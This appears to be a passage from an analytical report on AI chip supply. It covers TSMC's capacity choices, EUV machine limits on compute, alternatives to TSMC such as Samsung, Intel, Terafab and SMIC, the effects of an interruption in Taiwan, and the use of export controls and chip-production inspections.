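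TSMC and its customers also face different risks. If TSMC builds too much, it pays for the empty factories. If it builds too little, most of the loss falls on its customers and the AI companies, which get less compute, while TSMC still sells every wafer it makes. Huang named high utilization first among the reasons for TSMC's strong profits. TSMC could therefore reasonably build less than its customers want even if it believed their forecasts. The main pressure to build more is that a long shortage gives customers a reason to look for other suppliers. In October, Wei said that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others.

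Patel puts more weight on differences in how much growth companies expect. In his view, AI companies expect far more than chip designers do, and designers expect more than their suppliers. Each company plans for somewhat less than its customer asks for, so the shortfall grows along the supply chain.

With hindsight, TSMC invested too little in 2023 and 2024 to meet demand in 2026. Whether it is investing too little now is harder to judge, because that depends on demand in 2028 and 2029. Analysts expect TSMC's spending to keep rising. 张 cites 2027 forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs, $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey.

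### The EUV ceiling

Even with more money, the supply of EUV machines would eventually become another limit. Only ASML makes these machines, and Patel expects it to become the main constraint on AI compute by 2028 or 2029.

His calculation starts with the 55,000 N3 wafers in a gigawatt of Rubin capacity. Each wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. Another 6,000 N5 wafers and 170,000 memory wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine processes about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, so:

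passes per machine per year = 75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000

machines per gigawatt = 2,000,000 ÷ 590,000 ≈ 3.4

Patel rounds this to three and a half. He estimates that chipmakers already have 250–300 EUV machines, and that ASML's output will rise from about 70 a year in 2026 to about 100 in 2030. That would bring the total to around 700 by the end of the decade:

maximum output = 700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts per year

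The arithmetic is correct, but the result is an upper bound because it assumes that every EUV machine makes only AI chips. On the same assumption, the machines already installed could support 70–85 gigawatts a year, several times what the United States is adding in 2026.

Other simplifications make the limit too low. Patel deliberately ignores improvements in the machines' speed, which ASML has increased rapidly. If each machine processed 25% more wafers, the limit would rise to 250 gigawatts. ASML may also build more machines than he assumed. An analyst on TSMC's July call said that ASML had just announced an expansion of its EUV capacity for 2028. Patel doubts that ASML can expand very fast, because it relies on thousands of specialized suppliers, including Carl Zeiss for the optics. Newer chips also do more work per watt, so the same number of gigawatts can supply more compute.

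Older factories offer a partial way around the limit. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested making AI chips at 7 nm, as China does without EUV. Dylan Patel replied that this might happen if compute became valuable enough, but that the chips would perform much worse than their raw speed suggests, because large models run across many chips and lose time moving data between them. He cited Blackwell, which can be about 20 times faster than Hopper at running some models. But both chips use the same node family, so the example mostly shows the value of better design and networking, and designers could apply some of those improvements to 7 nm chips.

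At 200 gigawatts a year, the industry could meet OpenAI's goal of adding a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would take about a quarter of the total. But Elon Musk wants 100 gigawatts a year, and Patel thinks Anthropic and Google will each need about as much as OpenAI. Together the four would need more than 250 gigawatts a year, so the industry could not meet all their goals.

Reaching the 200-gigawatt ceiling would also require far more factories. At Patel's ratio, it would take 11 million N3 wafers a year, about seven times TSMC's rate at the end of 2025. Newer nodes would change the ratio, but on these numbers leading-edge capacity would have to grow by nearly 50% a year for five years. Memory makers would have to supply 34 million wafers a year for AI alone. If either expansion falls short, factories or memory will limit AI compute before EUV machines do.

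## Can chip designers leave TSMC, and what if its supply were interrupted?

Chip designers can move some work away from TSMC, but no other company could replace it within several years. Samsung already makes one Nvidia data-centre chip in volume, and Intel offers an alternative to TSMC's packaging. Most other options are contracts for future chips or are still under discussion. An interruption in Taiwan would therefore stop the supply of most new accelerators, but those already in data centres would keep running.

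### Why switching takes years

The logical design of a chip describes what its circuits compute, and a designer can take most of it to another foundry. The physical design, which fixes the position of every transistor and wire, follows the rules of one foundry's process. It also uses ready-made blocks, such as memory cells and HBM connections, that engineers have tested on that process.

To move to Samsung or Intel, a designer has to replace those blocks, lay out the chip again, check its speed and power use, and run test chips. The foundry then makes new masks (the patterned plates used in lithography) and works to improve the yield. The customer tests finished chips for reliability before putting them in servers.

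In July, Wei said that all this takes "about five years", according to TSMC. In January, he had estimated two to three years to design a product for an advanced process and one to two more to ramp up production, or three to five in total. In April, he gave the same ranges for building a factory and filling it. Design and construction can overlap, so five years is at the high end of his estimates.

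Wei also has a commercial reason to make leaving TSMC sound slow. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) cites supply-chain sources who said TSMC was asserting its bargaining power more and more openly.

A company can add a second manufacturer sooner if it plans for one, as Tesla did. Its AI5 chip reached tape-out, the point at which the finished design goes to the factory, at Samsung only months after it did at TSMC, according to Shilov (2026), in *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry*. Tesla had to pay for two physical designs. Nvidia moved its gaming GPUs from Samsung in 2020 to TSMC in 2022, but it already knew TSMC's processes well. Five years is a reasonable estimate for a designer starting from nothing, but one that has prepared should need less time.

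### Samsung

Samsung's most important AI product is Nvidia's Groq 3, a data-centre chip for running trained models. In August, Nvidia announced full production of the chip on Samsung's 4 nm process (Shaik, 2026, *Samsung Foundry begins full mass production of Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX chip*). Samsung starts about 10,000 wafers a month for it, and Wang expects more than 15,000 in 2027 (Wang, 2026, *Samsung Foundry sees higher 4nm volumes as Nvidia ramps Groq 3*).

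At 10,000 wafers a month, Samsung would process 120,000 a year, about 30% of the number the four largest designers used for accelerators in 2025. If their use of TSMC wafers doubles in 2026, Samsung's annual rate would equal about 13% of the combined Samsung and TSMC total. TSMC therefore no longer has a near-total share of those designers' accelerator wafers if Groq 3 counts as an accelerator.

However, wafer counts are a poor measure of compute here. Groq 3 stores data in fast on-chip memory instead of HBM, so it avoids the memory shortage. But each chip holds little data, and Nvidia sells it to work alongside Rubin GPUs, which TSMC still makes.

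The start-up Groq chose Samsung's 4 nm process in 2023, two years before Nvidia licensed Groq's technology, so Nvidia did not move an existing TSMC design to Samsung either. Wang also reports that Samsung's 4 nm capacity is tight and its prices are rising, which leaves little room for other customers.

Samsung's newer 2 nm process has a shorter track record. *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip* (Nam, 2026) reports that a Samsung engineer wrote in July that the company's factory in Taylor, Texas, would use the process to make AI5. Design & Reuse's *Samsung Starts 2nm AI5 Chip Production for Tesla FSD and Optimus* reports that production has since begun. The order shows that Samsung can win advanced work, but it adds little to data-centre supply because AI5 is mainly for cars and robots.

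Tesla has also contracted with Samsung for its successor, AI6. The $16.5 billion deal, signed in 2025, runs to 2033. That averages about $2 billion a year, or roughly 1% of TSMC's expected 2026 revenue, though Tesla's CEO, Elon Musk, has called the sum a minimum. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* notes Samsung's yield problems, which could limit how many working chips the contract produces.

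TechSpot's *Samsung's foundry is booming as TSMC struggles with demand* cites a Nikkei Asia report that Samsung has orders from, or is negotiating with, Google, Nvidia, Tesla, AMD and BYD. The report doesn't separate orders from negotiations, so it is weak evidence that Google or AMD will move an accelerator to Samsung.

### Intel: more help with packaging than with wafers

Intel's main offer to AI chip designers is EMIB, a packaging method that joins dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of through a large interposer. A newer version, EMIB-T, also carries power and signals vertically through the bridges. Press reports have linked EMIB to some of Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

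Such a chip would still depend on TSMC for its logic dies. Intel's packaging lets a designer finish more accelerators only if the designer has dies waiting for a CoWoS slot. It does not help a designer that cannot get enough N3 wafers.

Wei has welcomed competing packaging methods and does not expect TSMC to lose wafer orders because of them. He told analysts in July that wafer making and packaging are "two different things", and pointed out that ASE, a large packaging company, has not become a rival in wafers. But 张 reports that in October Wei did not directly answer an analyst who asked whether TSMC would take over packages that a competitor failed to deliver. A designer that chooses EMIB may therefore be unable to return to CoWoS quickly.

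Intel is further from making accelerator wafers for others. TSMC makes even Intel's own Gaudi 3 accelerator. When an analyst asked in January about possible partnerships between Intel and two TSMC customers, Nvidia and Apple, Wei called Intel formidable but said money alone could not shorten the years of preparation. Intel's clearest commitment on a future process is to Musk's Terafab project. In October, Intel reaffirmed a deal on its 14A node for the project, according to Shilov (2026), in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab*.

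### Terafab

Terafab is Musk's plan for a giant factory in Texas that would make chips for cars, humanoid robots and AI data centres in space. Intel joined the project in April 2026, and Musk has also discussed it with TSMC. The factory would supply only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, according to *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026). Google or Amazon would benefit only if Musk's companies then ordered less from TSMC.

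Musk and Wei have disagreed in public about who would run the factory. In early October, Musk said his companies would build and operate it and that TSMC could sublease part of it. A week later, Wei said he was open to different forms of ownership but that TSMC must operate any shared plant (박, 2026, *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기*). Musk wants to modify standard tools and build custom ones, and people in the industry told 박 that chipmakers fear losing their know-how to a future competitor, though Wei did not give this as his reason.

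By November, Musk may have been open to letting TSMC build and run Terafab after all, according to a DIGITIMES report cited in Seyfferth (2026), *Musk könnte TSMC laut Digitimes doch die Terafab betreiben lassen*. The project would then add another TSMC site rather than a new competitor. Even a plant started in April 2026 would not reach full output until 2029 to 2031, based on Wei's figures for building and ramping up a factory.

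### SMIC and Huawei

SMIC, China's largest foundry, makes Huawei's Ascend accelerators on a 7 nm-class process without EUV machines. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees US export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026, roughly double the 2025 number. That implies about 300,000 in 2025, which is more than Kessler's estimate but still far below Nvidia's output of millions.

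Even this supply relied partly on TSMC. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million Ascend dies for Huawei, which ordered them through intermediaries. SMIC gives China some protection against losing access to TSMC, but little to American designers, which face US restrictions on dealing with SMIC and would have to accept an older process.

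### A second company or a second location

Using a Samsung factory protects a chip designer against problems specific to TSMC, such as a faulty process, a price rise or a poor allocation of wafers. A TSMC factory in Arizona protects against an earthquake or blockade in Taiwan, but its customers still depend on TSMC. Samsung's plant in Texas protects against both kinds of problem, but only for the few chips designed for it.

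TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plan in July, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said the new money would probably pay for four or more additional plants, including packaging plants, but gave no firm schedule. TSMC says it wants about 30% of its capacity at 2 nm and below to be in Arizona once the site is complete. According to TSMC, an analyst asked in January when Arizona would reach that share, and Wei gave no date.

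Wei said in January that the first Arizona factory's defect rate was almost equal to Taiwan's, so production quality does not seem to be the obstacle. But Arizona receives each generation later because TSMC gives its newest node priority in Taiwan, where production can stay close to research and development. N2 entered volume production at two sites in Taiwan, while the second Arizona factory will start with the older N3.

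Packaging is a larger gap. Blackwell wafers made in Arizona have had to go to Taiwan for CoWoS, and in January TSMC was still applying for permits for its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona. Amkor, an American packaging company, plans to begin production at its own Arizona plant in 2028. If Taiwan were cut off before such plants open, there would be few places to turn Arizona's finished wafers into accelerators. Intel could package some, but only after the chip designers redesigned the packages.

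Taiwan will remain the centre of production. TSMC plans 13 leading-edge and packaging factories there over the next several years and five or six abroad, according to 张. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that the company is also considering Texas. Even if Arizona reaches 30% of the most advanced capacity, most of the rest will be in Taiwan.

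### What an interruption would do

Earthquakes are the most familiar danger and probably the least serious. After a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in April 2024, TSMC had more than 70% of its tools working again within ten hours and estimated its losses at about NT$3 billion (less than $100 million). A stronger earthquake closer to the main factories could do far more damage, but TSMC designs its buildings for this risk.

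A blockade could stop production without damaging a factory. The plants need imported chemicals, spare parts and fuel, and Taiwan generates more than 40% of its electricity from imported natural gas. During the disruption in the Middle East in April 2026, TSMC told investors that the government had secured gas supplies through at least May. That assurance depended on ships reaching Taiwan, because the island's gas storage covers less than two weeks of use.

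War could destroy the factories or scatter their staff, and recovery would then take years. Wei's figures imply that building replacement factories and ramping up production would take three to five years. The need to replace lost equipment would slow recovery further. On Patel's figures, if half of the world's EUV machines were lost in Taiwan, replacing them would take ASML's entire output for about two years at the 2026 rate.

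Most published estimates of the economic damage predate the AI boom. *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain in an Uncertain Era* (Boston Consulting Group and Semiconductor Industry Association, 2021) estimated that a one-year halt at Taiwan's foundries would cost electronics makers $490 billion in revenue, and that replacing the foundries would take at least three years and $350 billion. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics estimated that a war over Taiwan would cost about $10 trillion in the first year, or 10% of world output, and that a blockade would cost 5%. Bloomberg's figures include lost trade and financial damage as well as missing chips.

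The effect on AI compute would build up gradually. The following example assumes that the installed stock of compute would otherwise double every year, that no installed chips fail, and that the interruption cuts deliveries to a fraction *f* of their planned level from the first day. After *t* years:

shortfall = (1 − f) × (1 − 2⁻ᵗ)

The shortfall is the share of planned compute that is missing. The table starts from an installed stock of 100 and compares two illustrative values of *f*. A value of 10% is roughly the situation if only suppliers outside Taiwan can deliver, and 30% is a possible future in which Arizona has reached its goal and can package its own wafers.

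| Time since interruption | Planned stock | Stock if 10% of deliveries continue | Shortfall | Stock if 30% continue | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 119 | 102 | 14% | 106 | 11% |
| 6 months | 141 | 104 | 26% | 112 | 21% |
| 1 year | 200 | 110 | 45% | 130 | 35% |
| 2 years | 400 | 130 | 68% | 190 | 53% |

AI companies would keep the compute they had when the interruption began, so existing services could continue. They would not get the additional compute they had planned to use for larger models and more users. Companies that already owned many chips would gain an advantage over those still waiting for deliveries.

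The shortfall depends more on the growth rate than on how much supply survives. If the stock would otherwise have doubled only every two years, the shortfall after one year with 10% of deliveries would be 26% instead of 45%. Inventories and chips already in transit would delay the effect by some weeks. Chip failures would increase the shortfall, because replacements come from the same factories.

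A short interruption is much less harmful. If deliveries returned to their planned level after six months, the shortfall would be about 19% at the end of the first year and 9% at the end of the second. In practice the recovery would be slower, since wafers spend months in the factory and TSMC might have to scrap the partly finished ones.

### How governments use the concentration

Dependence on TSMC makes the AI chip supply fragile, but it also makes it easier to control. US export rules apply to foreign factories that use American technology, so restrictions on TSMC cover most of the world's advanced AI chips. The Huawei case exposed a weakness in these controls, which is that a foundry may not know who will end up using a die. In January 2025 the US government responded by presuming that advanced logic dies are controlled unless the designer or packaging company is approved or other evidence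 shows otherwise.

The US government also takes TSMC's scarce capacity into account in some export decisions. In January 2026 the Commerce Department agreed to consider licences for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a Hopper GPU. Exporters must show, among other things, that making the chips will not divert foundry capacity from products for US customers.

That condition is hard to check. The H200 and Blackwell both use the N5 family. When every line is full, each H200 wafer displaces another, but outsiders cannot tell whether the displaced wafer would have gone to an American AI company or a phone maker.

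Scher, Abecassis and colleagues want to use the same concentration to enforce an international agreement, under which countries would put AI chips in declared facilities and monitor the production of new ones. Because there are so few advanced factories, inspectors could in principle compare the wafers entering production with the accelerators leaving it.

Uncertain yields make it hard for inspectors to count accelerators. If a factory starts enough dies for 100,000 accelerators and die yield could be anywhere from 50% to 85%, inspectors could not tell whether dies for 35,000 accelerators had been scrapped or hidden. At the packaging stage, where yield is 95–99%, the uncertainty is only 4,000 accelerators. Inspectors would therefore learn more from packaging plants, or from the test records of individual dies. But inspections limited to CoWoS and HBM would miss chips such as Groq 3, which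 does not use HBM.

The main objection to export controls is that they encourage rivals to build their own supply. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that US restrictions strengthened Chinese competitors, and Huawei has more reason to buy from SMIC when it cannot buy from TSMC. Huang has an interest in making this argument, because Nvidia loses sales under the controls.

However, China's effort began before the broad US controls of 2022, and its national chip investment fund dates from 2014. The controls have probably increased demand for Chinese chips, while the lack of EUV machines has slowed the factories that make them. Which effect matters more depends on how soon China can mass-produce good chips without EUV or build its own EUV machines.

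Efforts to make supply safer could weaken these controls too. New factories run by Samsung, Intel or Musk's companies would reduce the damage from a crisis in Taiwan, but they would also give governments more companies to regulate and inspectors more sites to visit. TSMC's expansion in Arizona involves a smaller trade-off, because it spreads production geographically while one company still keeps the records.
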